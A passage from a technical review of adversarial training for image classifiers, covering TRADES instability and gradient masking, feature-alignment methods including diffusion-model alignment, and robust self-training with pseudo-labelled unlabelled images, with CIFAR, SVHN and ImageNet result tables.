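| 128 | 0.05 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| 128 | 0.1 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
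| 256 | 0.1 | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 512 | 0.1 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

Small values of β, small batches and high learning rates all made the failure more likely. Its frequency also varied by dataset. With a batch size of 256 and β = 1, one of six runs was unstable on CIFAR-10, compared with all ten on CIFAR-100. On Tiny ImageNet, two of three runs were unstable at β = 1 and all three at β = 3. *THAT* (2021) had already argued that TRADES behaves badly with many classes because classes with near-zero probability dominate its penalty.

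These runs kept the learning rate constant, which is unusual in practice. When Li and colleagues lowered it twice during training, none of three runs with β at 3 was unstable. If 70% of such runs were still unstable, three stable runs would occur by chance less than 3% of the time, so the usual schedule probably helps. With β at 1, all three runs failed even on this schedule, averaging 28.8% accuracy under PGD but 4.8% under AutoAttack.

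The proposed cause is that TRADES trains the network to reduce the divergence between its clean and adversarial outputs, while the attack is designed to increase it. A network can reduce the divergence by becoming robust, or by making its loss surface so jagged that the attack can no longer find a damaging perturbation. Li and colleagues examined one unstable run closely. When the instability began in epoch 102, the gradient of the KL term spiked while the cross-entropy gradient stayed fairly steady. In some epochs the network labelled attacked training images more accurately than clean ones, which should not happen if the attack works.

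Some runs recovered by themselves after an unusually large weight update, which suggested a remedy. After each epoch, the training procedure uses the gradient at the point where the attack stopped to estimate how much further the attack could raise the loss within the budget. If this value is large, the attack has not converged, and the procedure adds random noise to the images in the first ten batches of the next epoch to provoke a large update. It also never selects a checkpoint with a high value. In the unstable runs, this raised average AutoAttack accuracy from 12.9% to 20.0%, close to the 20.1% in regular runs. Adversarial weight perturbation, which also aims at a smoother loss, did not solve the problem.

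The usual β of 6 is mostly safe. Across all these experiments, only two of the 62 runs with that value were unstable, both on CIFAR-100 with a batch size of 128. None of the six CIFAR-10 runs was unstable, and the original CIFAR-10 network has remained robust under AutoAttack. Lowering β to recover clean accuracy is risky when PGD is the only check. In the two runs compared above, PGD would show a gain of 4.3 points, while AutoAttack shows a loss of 9.9.

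### The losses that survive

TRADES has the strongest evidence. Its lead over a well-trained baseline is small and comes partly from giving up clean accuracy, but separate groups have measured it with AutoAttack. Huang and colleagues report that the best recent recipes with generated images commonly use TRADES. IKL improves on their baseline when there is no extra data, but hardly at all when there are millions of generated images. Adversarial logit pairing might still help networks that train partly on clean images, but the evidence comes from PGD and one gradient-free attack, and predates AutoAttack. Clean logit pairing and logit squeezing have no remaining gains to explain.

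New penalties of this kind keep appearing. *RegMix* (2025), for instance, applies the KL divergence in both directions with unequal weights. A new loss now has to beat TRADES at a β of about 6, with well-chosen weight decay and early stopping, under AutoAttack and over several seeds. MART's published lead was measured with PGD and a few similar attacks, and Li and colleagues' results show that a single lucky seed can add four points to a PGD score.

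## Losses that align hidden features

TRADES and similar methods compare a network's outputs for an image and its attacked copy. Feature alignment makes a similar comparison in a hidden layer. Most classifiers consist of an encoder, which turns an image into a list of numbers called features, and a final linear layer, which turns the features into logits. On CIFAR-10, a WRN-28-10 has 640 features but only ten logits, so the features can change in many ways without changing any logit. Only a feature penalty penalizes those changes, so it gives training a more detailed signal but may constrain features that don't affect the answer.

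### What to align the features with

The obvious target for the attacked image's features, z′, is the network's own features for the clean image, z, and the simplest penalty is the squared distance ‖z′ − z‖². But a network can reduce this penalty to zero by giving every image the same features. This failure, called feature collapse, leaves the network unable to tell classes apart. The classification loss prevents total collapse, but *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2024) reports that the gradients of the two losses conflict and that this can lower classification accuracy.

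The paper attributes the conflict to the penalty's effect on the clean features. Suppose a feature that helps to identify cats has the value 3 on a clean image and 1 on the attacked copy. The penalty pushes the clean value down as hard as it pushes the attacked value up, so it damages a useful feature. The paper proposes a stop-gradient, which treats the clean value as a constant, as the square brackets do in the decomposition of the KL divergence. The clean value can still change, because the same weights compute both values, but the penalty no longer pushes it towards the attacked one.

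The other option is to use features from a separate, frozen network, called the teacher. The network being trained can no longer satisfy the penalty by collapsing, because the teacher's features differ from image to image. However, those features suit the task the teacher learned, which may not include resisting attacks.

Addepalli, Dey and Babu (2024), in *ProFeAT*, measured how much a network loses by copying such a teacher too closely. Their teacher had learned from CIFAR-100 images without labels or attacks. A linear classifier on its features had 70.85% clean accuracy and zero robust accuracy. They trained a WRN-34-10 to match these features and to keep its own features stable under attack, then trained a linear classifier on top. The resulting model reached 50.71% clean accuracy and 24.63% robust accuracy under the GAMA attack.

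They then added a projection head, a small trainable network that transforms the student's features before the comparison with the teacher. Clean accuracy rose to 57.51%, while robust accuracy barely changed, at 24.10%. They also measured the cosine similarity between the student's and teacher's features, which is the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers and depends on their direction but not their length. For example, (3, 4) and (6, 8) have a similarity of 1, while (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of 0.96. Adding the head lowered the similarity from 0.78 to 0.18, because the head learned to do most of the matching and the student's own features could differ from the teacher's.

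### Feature scattering

Zhang and Wang (2019), in *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks Using Feature Scattering-based Adversarial Training*, used features to choose the training perturbations. They were concerned about label leaking, in which a perturbation made with the correct label reveals that label to the network. Their attack ignores labels and tries to move the features of a whole batch of n images away from the clean ones:

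$$\max_{x'}\ \min_{T}\ \sum_{i,j}T_{ij}\left(1-\cos\left(f(x_i),f(x'_j)\right)\right)$$

Here f(x) stands for the features, and T_ij is the weight with which clean image i is matched to attacked image j. Each row and each column of T sums to 1/n. The inner minimum is the optimal transport distance, which is the smallest weighted sum of feature distances that any matching between the two sets can give. The network then trains on the attacked images with ordinary cross-entropy. Because no explicit penalty pulls features together, feature scattering is a borderline case of alignment. Its "features" are also the values just before the final probabilities, which are the logits in an ordinary classifier.

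With this matching, the training attack can gain almost nothing by making one image in a batch look like another, although a real attacker would want to do that. Suppose a batch contains a cat and a truck, and the attack moves each image's features to a cosine distance of 0.9 from its own clean features but 0.1 from the other's. Matching each image with itself gives an average distance of 0.9, but matching them crosswise gives 0.1, so the optimal transport distance is 0.1.

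Zhang and Wang trained a WRN-28-10 with a single attack step per update and label smoothing of 0.5. Both choices can contribute to gradient masking. The table compares their CIFAR-10 results with the later tests by Croce and Hein, all at 8/255. Zhang and Wang trained their own standard network, while Croce and Hein tested the public one from Mądry and colleagues.

| Attack | Tested by | Standard adversarial training | Feature scattering |
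|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 20 steps | Zhang and Wang | 44.9% | 70.5% |
| PGD on the logit margin, 100 steps | Zhang and Wang | 45.4% | 60.6% |
| APGD, cross-entropy | Croce and Hein | 44.75% | 64.42% |
| Square Attack | Croce and Hein | 53.10% | 59.12% |
| APGD, DLR, any wrong class | Croce and Hein | 46.03% | 48.96% |
| APGD, DLR, nine wrong classes in turn | Croce and Hein | 44.28% | 37.29% |
| AutoAttack | Croce and Hein | 44.04% | 36.64% |

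Feature scattering was 25.6 points more accurate than standard adversarial training under PGD, but 7.4 points less accurate under AutoAttack. Targeting each wrong class in turn lowered the accuracy of feature scattering by 11.7 points and that of standard adversarial training by only 1.75. Square Attack also found more errors in the feature scattering model than APGD with cross-entropy did, which is a typical symptom of gradient masking.

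The original paper contained some warning signs. On SVHN, increasing PGD from 20 to 100 steps lowered accuracy from 62.9% to 52.0%. Zhang and Wang checked for masking by attacking their network with adversarial examples made on two other networks. Their network labelled at least 79.8% of these examples correctly, so they concluded that its robustness was genuine. But examples made on another network are a weak test, because the attacker never uses the target network's own responses.

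The masking also undermines their ablation, an experiment that removes or replaces one component. When they replaced optimal transport by matching each image only with its own attacked copy, accuracy under the 100-step margin attack fell from 60.6% to 50.6%. They took this drop as evidence for optimal transport, but optimal transport may have added masking instead of robustness.

### Feature denoising on ImageNet

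Feature denoising also acts on hidden features, but through the network's architecture, without an extra loss. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, noticed that perturbations barely visible in an image cause strong activity in irrelevant parts of a network's feature maps, the grids of values that its layers compute. They added four blocks that smooth these maps. The best version replaces the features at each position i with a weighted average over all positions:

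$$y_i=\frac{\sum_j w(x_i,x_j)\,x_j}{\sum_j w(x_i,x_j)}$$

The weight w is larger for positions with similar features, so activity that appears in only one place tends to average out. A trainable layer then adds the smoothed map to the original, and training sets the strength of the smoothing. Unlike MeanSparse, these blocks are included in adversarial training and have ordinary gradients.

The denoising blocks raised a ResNet-152's accuracy on ImageNet from 52.5% to 55.7% under ten-step PGD with a budget of 16/255. Xie and colleagues compared the 55.7% with the 27.9% reported for adversarial logit pairing. Denoising doesn't explain most of that gap, because their ResNet-101 without the blocks already scored 49.7%. They had trained it with 30 attack steps per update on 128 GPUs. The denoising network's accuracy fell to 42.6% under 2,000 attack steps. All these attacks tried to make the network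 predict a randomly chosen wrong class, which is harder than causing any error, so the figures aren't comparable with RobustBench's.

Outsiders tested the method in a 2018 competition, and a network based on it came first. It correctly labelled 50.6% of a secret set of images against 48 attackers, about ten percentage points more than the runner-up. The attackers didn't have the network's weights, and the contest tested the complete system, so the result doesn't confirm the 3.2-point gain attributed to the blocks.

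### Alignment with a diffusion model

In February 2026, Huang and colleagues introduced diffusion representation alignment, which uses a frozen diffusion model as its teacher. Diffusion models learn to generate images by removing noise from corrupted ones, so their features might capture what a picture shows while ignoring small disturbances. Huang and colleagues found that a linear classifier on these features resisted small perturbations better than an ordinary network, but was much less robust than an adversarially trained network when larger perturbations were allowed.

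Huang and colleagues also retested a 2025 classifier by Yagoda, Abu-Hussein and Giryes, who had used frozen diffusion features directly and reported 46.0% accuracy under AutoAttack. That classifier adds random noise to its input. When the retest averaged the attack's gradient over the noise, accuracy fell to 17.3%.

In the alignment method, the diffusion model is only a guide during training. For each image x with label y, the trainer first makes an attacked copy x̂. The classifier's encoder h computes features for x̂, and a three-layer projection head g transforms them. The diffusion model receives the clean image with a little noise added, written x_t, along with the noise level t and the label. Its features d come from the narrowest part of its network, averaged over all positions. The total loss is

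$$L=L_{\text{TRADES}}-\lambda\cos\left(g(h(\hat{x})),\ d(x_t,t,y)\right)$$

With λ at 1.2, the paper's value, raising the cosine similarity from 0.6 to 0.8 lowers the total loss by 0.24. The gradient updates only the classifier and the head, so the target stays fixed. After training, the classifier runs without the head or the diffusion model, at its usual speed. Training takes about 4% longer on the CIFAR datasets and 13% longer on ImageNet.

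Huang and colleagues chose the noise level by looking for the one that gave linear classifiers on the diffusion features the best clean accuracy. A little noise hides irrelevant detail, but a lot destroys the content. They settled on a standard deviation of 0.1 for CIFAR, though the exact value matters little. With one million generated training images, levels of 0.05, 0.1, 0.25 and 0.5 gave robust accuracies between 63.91% and 64.30%, all above the 63.35% without alignment. With more than one million generated images, they added a second, randomly chosen noise level for each image and averaged the two similarities.

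The next table gives their CIFAR-10 results under AutoAttack at 8/255. ViT-B/2 is a transformer that processes the image in patches of 2 × 2 pixels.

| Network | Generated images | Clean, without | Clean, with alignment | Robust, without | Robust, with alignment | Robust gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-10 | none | 84.62% | 89.18% | 55.27% | 57.71% | 2.44 |
| WRN-28-10 | 1 million | 91.12% | 92.32% | 63.35% | 64.09% | 0.74 |
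| WRN-28-10 | 20 million | 92.44% | 93.17% | 67.31% | 67.86% | 0.55 |
| ViT-B/2 | 20 million | 92.21% | 93.26% | 66.41% | 67.68% | 1.27 |
| ViT-B/2 | 50 million | 94.35% | 95.13% | 71.31% | 72.03% | 0.72 |

The alignment results are averages of three runs, with standard deviations in robust accuracy of 0.03 to 0.20 points, while the CIFAR baselines are published numbers or tests of released networks. This difference hardly matters for a gain of 2.44 points, but it does for one of 0.55. When Wu and colleagues reran the 20-million-image baseline, it scored slightly higher, which would reduce that gain to 0.44. With the same data, IKL's robust accuracy was only 0.11 points below alignment's, but its clean accuracy was a full point lower.

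The result with one million images depends on training time. The networks in that row trained for 400 epochs, and a baseline trained for 800 reached 63.96% robust accuracy, only 0.13 points below the aligned network. Much of the robust gain could therefore come from faster learning, which is still useful if it halves training time. The longer baseline's clean accuracy was 91.43%, still 0.9 points below the aligned network's. Huang and colleagues didn't report an aligned network trained for 800 epochs, which would show whether the robust gain persists.

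The ImageNet experiments are better controlled, because the same team trained the networks with and without alignment, three times each. All of them started from networks pretrained with DINOv3, a method that learns from images without labels. These are the results under AutoAttack at 4/255:

| Network | Generated images | Clean, without | Clean, with alignment | Robust, without | Robust, with alignment |
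|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | none | 71.91% | 74.53% | 49.40% | 51.77% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 4 million | 74.40% | 76.30% | 54.34% | 56.42% |
| ViT-B/16 | none | 73.75% | 76.23% | 51.62% | 52.95% |
| ViT-B/16 | 4 million | 74.67% | 76.86% | 54.88% | 55.53% |

Robust accuracy rose by 0.65 to 2.4 points and clean accuracy by about two points or more, so the method isn't just trading clean accuracy for robustness. The smallest robust gain is about three times the larger of the two standard deviations involved. A ViT-B/16 trained from scratch also improved, from 48.06% to 50.24%. On CIFAR-100 with one million generated images, robust accuracy rose by 0.55 points for the WRN-28-10 and 0.91 points for the ViT-B/2.

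### Why the teacher matters

Alignment with the wrong teacher can be worse than no alignment. Huang and colleagues trained the diffusion model's encoder to classify noisy images instead of removing the noise, then used its features as the target. This encoder classified about as accurately as a linear classifier on the diffusion features. But with one million generated images, the student aligned with it reached a robust accuracy of 62.62%, compared with 63.35% without alignment and 64.09% when aligned with the diffusion model. Training on noisy images is evidently not enough to make an encoder a good teacher. Huang and colleagues attribute the diffusion model's advantage to its training on image generation, a plausible explanation that rests largely on this one comparison.

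Other teachers had mixed results. Stable Diffusion 1.5, a general image generator, raised robust accuracy by only 0.25 points. On ImageNet, Huang and colleagues also tried features from DINOv3, MAE and CLIP, three methods for learning image features. Training broke down within a few epochs each time, even with λ reduced to 0.1. They suggest that these features change too much under perturbations to serve as targets. Addepalli and colleagues trained robust networks with a non-robust, self-supervised teacher, so the teacher's lack of robustness cannot fully explain the failures. But they compared the student with the teacher on clean images, whereas Huang and colleagues aligned features on attacked images.

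Alignment with a diffusion model also seems to counteract partial feature collapse. Huang and colleagues counted how many independent directions in the feature space a WRN-28-10 needs to keep 99% of its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. The network needed 14 after adversarial training alone and 42 when alignment was added. When the training data included generated images, alignment raised the number from 11 to 15. More directions don't necessarily mean more robustness, since generated images reduced the number from 14 to 11 but improved robust accuracy far more than alignment did.

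### Robust Alignment

Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, argue that hidden features should be allowed to change under attack as long as the label stays the same. In their definition, the features in every layer should move in proportion to the perturbation:

$$h(x+\mu\Delta)-h(x)=\mu\left(h(x')-h(x)\right),\qquad 0\le\mu\le1$$

Here x′ is the attacked image, Δ the full perturbation and μ the fraction of it applied. Half the perturbation should therefore cause half the change in the features, though features that never change also satisfy the equation. Wang and colleagues present the equation as a concept and don't train on it directly.

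Their April 2026 method instead makes two changes to the training procedure. The first is to attack boundary samples with only a tenth of the perturbation budget. Boundary samples are images that the network labels correctly but that a perturbation of this size, 0.8/255, can make it misclassify. In a preliminary experiment with a ResNet-18, weakening the attack on these images barely affected robustness, and using a small perturbation instead of the full one improved clean accuracy. Weakening the attack on the other correctly classified images greatly reduced robustness.

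The second change is a penalty on predictions. The trainer makes two versions of an image by random cropping and flipping, attacks both, and blends the attacked versions. The penalty pushes the prediction for this blend toward the same blend of the predictions for the two clean versions. If the clean versions get "cat" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7, and the blend is 30% the first and 70% the second, the target is 0.76. In practice, Robust Alignment is therefore a form of output pairing. A theorem links the penalty to smoother predictions, but it assumes a vanishingly small attack budget.

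Wang and colleagues trained each network three times and tested it with AutoAttack at 8/255. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, their method scored 47.94%, compared with 46.74% for standard adversarial training and 47.72% for the best of four baselines. Its lead over standard adversarial training was 1.2 points, less than half the 2.7 points measured under ten-step PGD, a weaker attack. Their result for standard adversarial training also looks low, because Pang and colleagues had already reached 48.51% with it on the same architecture, which is higher than the new method's score.

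The WRN-28-10 baselines are more convincing, since both are within 0.2 points of those that Gowal and colleagues measured. On this network, a variant of the method that borrows from MART reached 52.10% robust accuracy, against 51.88% for TRADES, a difference smaller than the variation between the variant's runs. The evidence for the basic version is stronger on clean accuracy, where it scored 87.54% against 85.35% for TRADES, with nearly equal robust accuracy (51.76%).

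A third version added the two changes to ReBAT, an existing method that uses weight averaging. On a PreActResNet-18, a close variant of the ResNet-18, it reached 51.65% on CIFAR-10 and 28.08% on CIFAR-100. The best earlier methods in the comparison reached 50.75% and 27.63%. These gains of 0.9 and 0.45 points are larger than those over the simple baselines, but many of the competing figures come from other papers.

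The teams that introduced diffusion alignment and Robust Alignment in 2026 have both released their code, but no outside group appears to have published results from rerunning either method.

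## Unlabelled data and pseudo-labels

All the methods so far can work with the labelled images alone. In 2019, four research groups independently studied whether adding images that nobody had labelled could make networks more robust. The argument for using them has three premises:

1. Learning to resist attacks takes more images than learning to classify unaltered ones.
2. People don't have to label the additional images.
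3. Pseudo-labels, which an already trained classifier assigns to those images, are accurate enough to train on.

### A model in which robustness needs more data

Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues supported the first premise in 2018 with a simple mathematical model. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, used the same model to study unlabelled data. Each input x is a list of d numbers from one of two equally likely classes, y = +1 or y = −1:

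$$x=y\mu+\sigma z,\qquad z\sim\mathcal{N}(0,I)$$

Here μ is the average input of class +1, −μ is the average input of class −1, z is Gaussian noise and σ is the size of the noise. The learner doesn't know μ. Carmon and colleagues set ‖μ‖² = d and σ = (n₀d)^(1/4), where n₀ is the number of labelled examples that is enough for useful ordinary accuracy. Each coordinate of the input is then only weak evidence of the class, so a classifier has to combine many of them.

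Suppose d is 10,000, n₀ is 1 and every entry of μ is 1. The noise σ is then 10, ten times the signal. Let the attacker change each number by up to 0.25. The learner multiplies each labelled example by its label and averages the results to get a list of weights, θ. It then classifies a new input by the sign of the score θ·x. For inputs from class +1, the model gives approximately these values:

| Weights learned from | Average score | Standard deviation | Reduction by the attack | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
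|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 labelled example | 10,000 | 10,050 | 20,050 | 84% | 16% |
| 10 labelled examples | 10,000 | 3,320 | 6,620 | 99.9% | 85% |
| The true μ | 10,000 | 1,000 | 2,500 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

With one example, the weights are mostly noise and have an average size of about 8. The attacker shifts every number by 0.25 against the sign of its weight, which lowers the score by 0.25 × 8 × 10,000, or about 20,000. Averaging ten examples reduces the noise in the weights, which weakens the attack. One example is enough for 84% ordinary accuracy, but reaching about the same robust accuracy takes ten examples. The gap widens as d grows. If d is 100 million, one example still gives 84% ordinary accuracy, but reaching the same robust accuracy takes about 460 examples.

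These numbers are for one particular learning rule. Schmidt and colleagues also proved a limit for every rule, which Carmon and colleagues restate. If the number of labelled examples is at most

$$\frac{\varepsilon^2\sqrt{n_0d}}{8\log d}$$

then the expected robust accuracy is essentially no better than guessing. With d at 100 million, this rules out success with four examples or fewer, so the proven gap is much smaller than the one for the averaging rule. With d at 10,000, it rules out nothing.

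An objection to the first premise is that photographs are very unlike this model. In the model, any sufficiently accurate linear classifier is also robust. But when Carmon and colleagues trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10 plus 500,000 pseudo-labelled images, it had 96.4% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. More data evidently doesn't make a network robust without adversarial training. Robust overfitting is better evidence that data is scarce, because Carmon and colleagues saw robust accuracy decline late in training only when they left out the extra images.

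### Why the extra examples may not need labels

The same model shows how unlabelled examples can help. The classifier learned from one labelled example is right 84% of the time. Self-training uses this classifier to assign pseudo-labels to 100 new examples, then multiplies each example by its pseudo-label and averages the results.

About 84 of the 100 examples contribute μ to the average and the 16 mislabelled ones contribute −μ, so the new weights contain 0.68μ plus noise. The wrong labels shrink the signal but hardly change its direction, and the classifier's predictions depend only on the direction of the weights. Averaging 100 examples removes most of the noise. The average score is now about 6,800, with a standard deviation of about 1,210, and the attack lowers it by about 2,440. Robust accuracy therefore rises from 16% to over 99% without any more labelled examples.

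In this example, an unlabelled input is worth 0.68², or 0.46, of a labelled one. If the pseudo-labels were only 60% correct, it would be worth 0.2², or 0.04. The second premise therefore depends on the third, because the extra data can do without human labels only if the pseudo-labels are reasonably good.

Carmon and colleagues proved that 4ε²√(n₀d) labelled examples suffice for 99.9% robust accuracy when d is large enough. With self-training, n₀ labelled examples and 288ε²√(n₀d) unlabelled ones suffice. In these guarantees, the number of unlabelled examples used in self-training is 72 times the number of labelled examples used without it, a factor that doesn't grow with d. In *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019) independently proved a similar result, that one labelled example and a number of unlabelled ones proportional to ε²√d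 give 99% robust accuracy.

### Robust self-training

For neural networks, Carmon and colleagues turned the idea into a procedure called robust self-training:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the labelled images, without attacks.
2. Use this classifier to assign a pseudo-label to every unlabelled image.
3. Train a new network on both sets with a robust loss, and multiply the loss on the pseudo-labelled images by a weight w.

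The first network only has to label clean images, so it can be more accurate than any robust network. Its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 96.0%. For the final step, Carmon and colleagues used TRADES with β = 6. Each batch had 128 labelled and 128 pseudo-labelled images, which is equivalent to w = 0.1 because there were ten times as many pseudo-labelled images as labelled ones.

The 500,000 extra images came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of 32 × 32 pictures that its creators had gathered by entering keywords into search engines. CIFAR-10 is itself a hand-labelled subset of this collection. These are the main results at 8/255, under a PGD attack with 40 steps and five restarts:

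| Training | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, released network | WRN-34-10 | 84.9% | 55.4% |
| TRADES, rerun with early stopping | WRN-28-10 | 84.5% | 54.1% |
| TRADES with the penalty also applied to the extra images, no pseudo-labels | WRN-28-10 | 83.2% | 56.5% |
| Robust self-training | WRN-28-10 | 89.7% | 62.5% |

Robust self-training beat the released TRADES network by about seven points in robust accuracy and almost five points in clean accuracy. Its robust accuracy was also about five points above the previous best, which used pre-training on labelled images. Applying the TRADES penalty to the extra images without pseudo-labels gave much smaller gains.

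The gain persists under AutoAttack, where the network's accuracy is 59.53%, more than five points above even Pang and colleagues' better-tuned TRADES. Gowal and colleagues, using their own code, gained 7.6 points by adding unlabelled images when training a WRN-28-10.

Carmon and colleagues also tested certified robustness, which no stronger attack can later disprove. They used randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common answer. A theorem gives an ℓ2 distance within which no perturbation can change that answer, with a small chance of error because the number of copies is finite. Robust self-training raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by three to five points over the same method with labelled data only, a gain that gradient masking can't explain.

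SVHN allows a more direct comparison between pseudo-labels and true labels, because it comes with 531,000 extra labelled images. Carmon and colleagues hid these labels and trained a WRN-16-8 with pseudo-labels, then trained another with the true labels. The perturbation budget was 4/255.

| Training data | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 73,000 labelled images | 94.7% | 75.3% |
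| The same, plus 531,000 pseudo-labelled images | 97.1% | 86.0% |
| The same, plus 531,000 images with true labels | 97.5% | 86.4% |

Certified accuracy rose by a little over four points at the three nonzero distances reported. In every comparison, pseudo-labels came within a point of true labels. However, only 1.6% of the pseudo-labels were wrong, because the extra images are easier to classify than the test images. The comparisons are therefore strong evidence that these images didn't need human labels, but a weak test of whether training can tolerate wrong labels.

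### Unsupervised adversarial training

Uesato and colleagues called their approach unsupervised adversarial training and tried two losses for the unlabelled images. One is the TRADES penalty, which treats the clean prediction as a constant here and needs no pseudo-labels. The other is the standard adversarial training loss, with pseudo-labels from an ordinary classifier.

With many unlabelled CIFAR-10 images, the pseudo-label loss was clearly better. On SVHN the two were about equal, and combining them gave the best results. Carmon and colleagues had also found pseudo-labels better than a penalty alone, so two teams using different code agree on this for CIFAR-10.

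In their main experiment, Uesato and colleagues kept the labels for only a small part of each training set, then added the remaining images, first without labels and then with their true labels. The results below are for the combined loss under a 20-step attack, with a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.01 on SVHN.

| Dataset | Labelled images | Unlabelled images | Labelled images only | With unlabelled images | With true labels for all |
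|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 4,000 | 32,000 | 32.5% | 54.1% | 55.5% |
| SVHN | 1,000 | 60,000 | 66.0% | 84.4% | 86.2% |

The paper reports that unlabelled images gave over 95% of the improvement that labelled ones did. The accuracies in the table give slightly lower shares of 94% on CIFAR-10 (21.6 of 23.0 points) and 91% on SVHN (18.4 of 20.2 points). The paper's figures of 97.6% and 97.9% seem to be ratios of the final accuracies (84.4 divided by 86.2, for example), not shares of the improvement. The conclusion still holds, since unlabelled images provided more than 90% of the gain on both datasets.

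The results with all 50,000 CIFAR-10 labels plus images from Tiny Images are less impressive. For these, Uesato and colleagues also used MultiTargeted, a stronger attack that targets each wrong class in turn, with 200 steps and 20 restarts per class.

| Training | Extra images | Clean accuracy | 20-step attack | MultiTargeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, WRN-34-10 | none | 84.92% | 57.11% | 52.58% |
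| Combined loss, WRN-34-8 | 100,000 | 86.04% | 59.41% | 52.64% |
| Combined loss, WRN-34-8 | 200,000 | 85.85% | 62.18% | 53.35% |
| Combined loss, WRN-34-8 | 500,000 | 78.34% | 58.04% | 48.99% |
| Combined loss, WRN-106-8 | 200,000 | 86.46% | 63.65% | 56.30% |

At the same depth, 200,000 extra images added 5.1 points under the weaker attack but only 0.8 under the stronger one. The comparison somewhat favours TRADES, whose network was wider. The reported gain of almost four points comes from a network three times as deep, and there is no result for that network without extra images. Part of the gain may therefore come from the network's size, although Uesato and colleagues found that the smaller networks underfitted the larger training set.

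Carmon and colleagues' WRN-28-10 scored about three points higher under AutoAttack than the much deeper network did under MultiTargeted. The attacks differ, but both are strong. Unlabelled images can therefore improve robustness substantially, but how much they help depends on the training recipe.

### How accurate the pseudo-labels must be

Uesato and colleagues tested the third premise by making the pseudo-labels worse. They cut the labelling classifier's training set from 20,000 images to 500, which raised its error rate from 7% to 48%. Robust accuracy barely changed until the error rate passed about 23%. Even at 48%, the final network's robust accuracy was 6.3 points higher than that of networks trained on the labelled images alone. When they instead replaced labels at random, robust accuracy was nearly flat up to 20% errors and fell by less than ten points at 50%.

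Wrong labels did more harm in ordinary training, where each additional percentage point of errors by the labelling classifier lowered the network's clean accuracy by 0.78 points. Uesato and colleagues suggest that a network mainly learns from the unlabelled images to give the same answer before and after an attack. It can still learn this from an image of a cat labelled "dog", even though the wrong label harms classification.

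Zhang, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Where is the Bottleneck of Adversarial Learning with Unlabeled Data?*, objected that pseudo-labels are often not accurate enough. Their labelling classifier was right on only about 73% of the unlabelled images when given 4,000 CIFAR-10 labels, and on about 82% when given 1,000 SVHN labels. They replaced it with two networks that learn from both labelled and unlabelled images. Training rewards the networks for agreeing on the unlabelled images, so each can correct some of the other's mistakes. Each network also learns from adversarial examples made against the other, which keeps the two from becoming identical.

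This method, called deep co-training, raised pseudo-label accuracy to 80–90% on CIFAR-10 and 89–92% on SVHN. The final networks also had higher clean and robust accuracy. However, all the tests used PGD with at most 20 steps, on small networks. Some of the networks used TRADES with a penalty weight of 1, a setting at which Li and colleagues later found frequent gradient masking. The improvement also appeared with standard adversarial training, which is better evidence than the TRADES results.

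The two sets of results are compatible. An error rate of 27% is just beyond the range in which Uesato and colleagues saw little effect, so better labels could well help at that rate. With all 50,000 CIFAR-10 labels, the labelling classifier's error rate on test images is only 4%, so there is much less to gain. Using 8,000 labels and their unlabelled images, Carmon and colleagues matched the robust accuracy of TRADES with 50,000 labels. With 2,000 labels, robust accuracy was about two points lower. But they had chosen the unlabelled images with a classifier trained on all 50,000 labels, so these experiments still depended indirectly on the missing labels.

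### Which images to add, and how many

Most pictures in Tiny Images don't belong to any CIFAR-10 class, so both teams had to filter the collection. Carmon and colleagues trained a classifier with eleven outputs, one for each CIFAR-10 class and one for "none of these". As examples of the eleventh class, they used a million random pictures whose keywords didn't appear in CIFAR-10. For each CIFAR-10 class, they then kept the 50,000 pictures that the classifier assigned to it with the most confidence. Many of the pictures labelled as frogs or deer showed something else, but the team estimated that 90–95% of the selected pictures were relevant.

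Uesato and colleagues first selected pictures by keyword, then ranked them with an ordinary ten-class classifier. This left roughly a million candidates for "dog" but only about 50,000 for "deer" or "frog". Some classes had too few images for the set of 500,000, so they duplicated images to keep the classes balanced. They attribute the poor result with this set to irrelevant images. Carmon and colleagues did well with the same number of images from the same collection, which suggests that selection matters a great deal. But the losses and batch sizes also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of selection.

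The Gaussian model helps explain why irrelevant inputs make self-training less efficient. If only half the unlabelled inputs carry any signal, their average contains half as much of μ but just as much noise. Self-training then needs four times as many inputs in total, or twice as many relevant ones. In general, the total needed is inversely proportional to the square of the relevant share.

Real networks still became more robust when some of the unlabelled images were irrelevant. Carmon and colleagues replaced part of their 500,000 selected images with random ones from Tiny Images and trained a smaller network, a WRN-40-2. Performance was close to that with the full selection when they kept 80% of the selected images, and there was still a noticeable gain when they kept 50%. With only random images, the gain under PGD was negligible, and certified accuracy fell below that of a network trained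 without extra data. Uesato and colleagues trained on 4,000 labelled and 32,000 unlabelled images, and robust accuracy fell from 54.1% to 48.6% when the unlabelled images came from Tiny Images instead of CIFAR-10.

Copies of test images in the unlabelled data can also inflate a score without making the network more robust. Carmon and colleagues removed every image within a certain ℓ2 distance of a CIFAR-10 test image. In the first version of their paper, Uesato and colleagues removed only exact duplicates. Removing near-duplicates as well lowered robust accuracy by 0.5 to 2 points in all the affected experiments. That drop is larger than many of the gains claimed for new losses, and a rerun with the same contaminated images would have reproduced the inflated scores.

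In tests by Carmon and colleagues, 100,000 extra images gave about half the gain of 500,000, while 40,000 gave a lower score than the TRADES baseline, which they attributed to unsuitable training settings. They guessed that the benefit would plateau at around 500,000 images with their network and training time, but warned against extrapolating. Later results with millions of generated images suggest that any plateau was due to their training recipe, not a general limit on the benefit of extra data.

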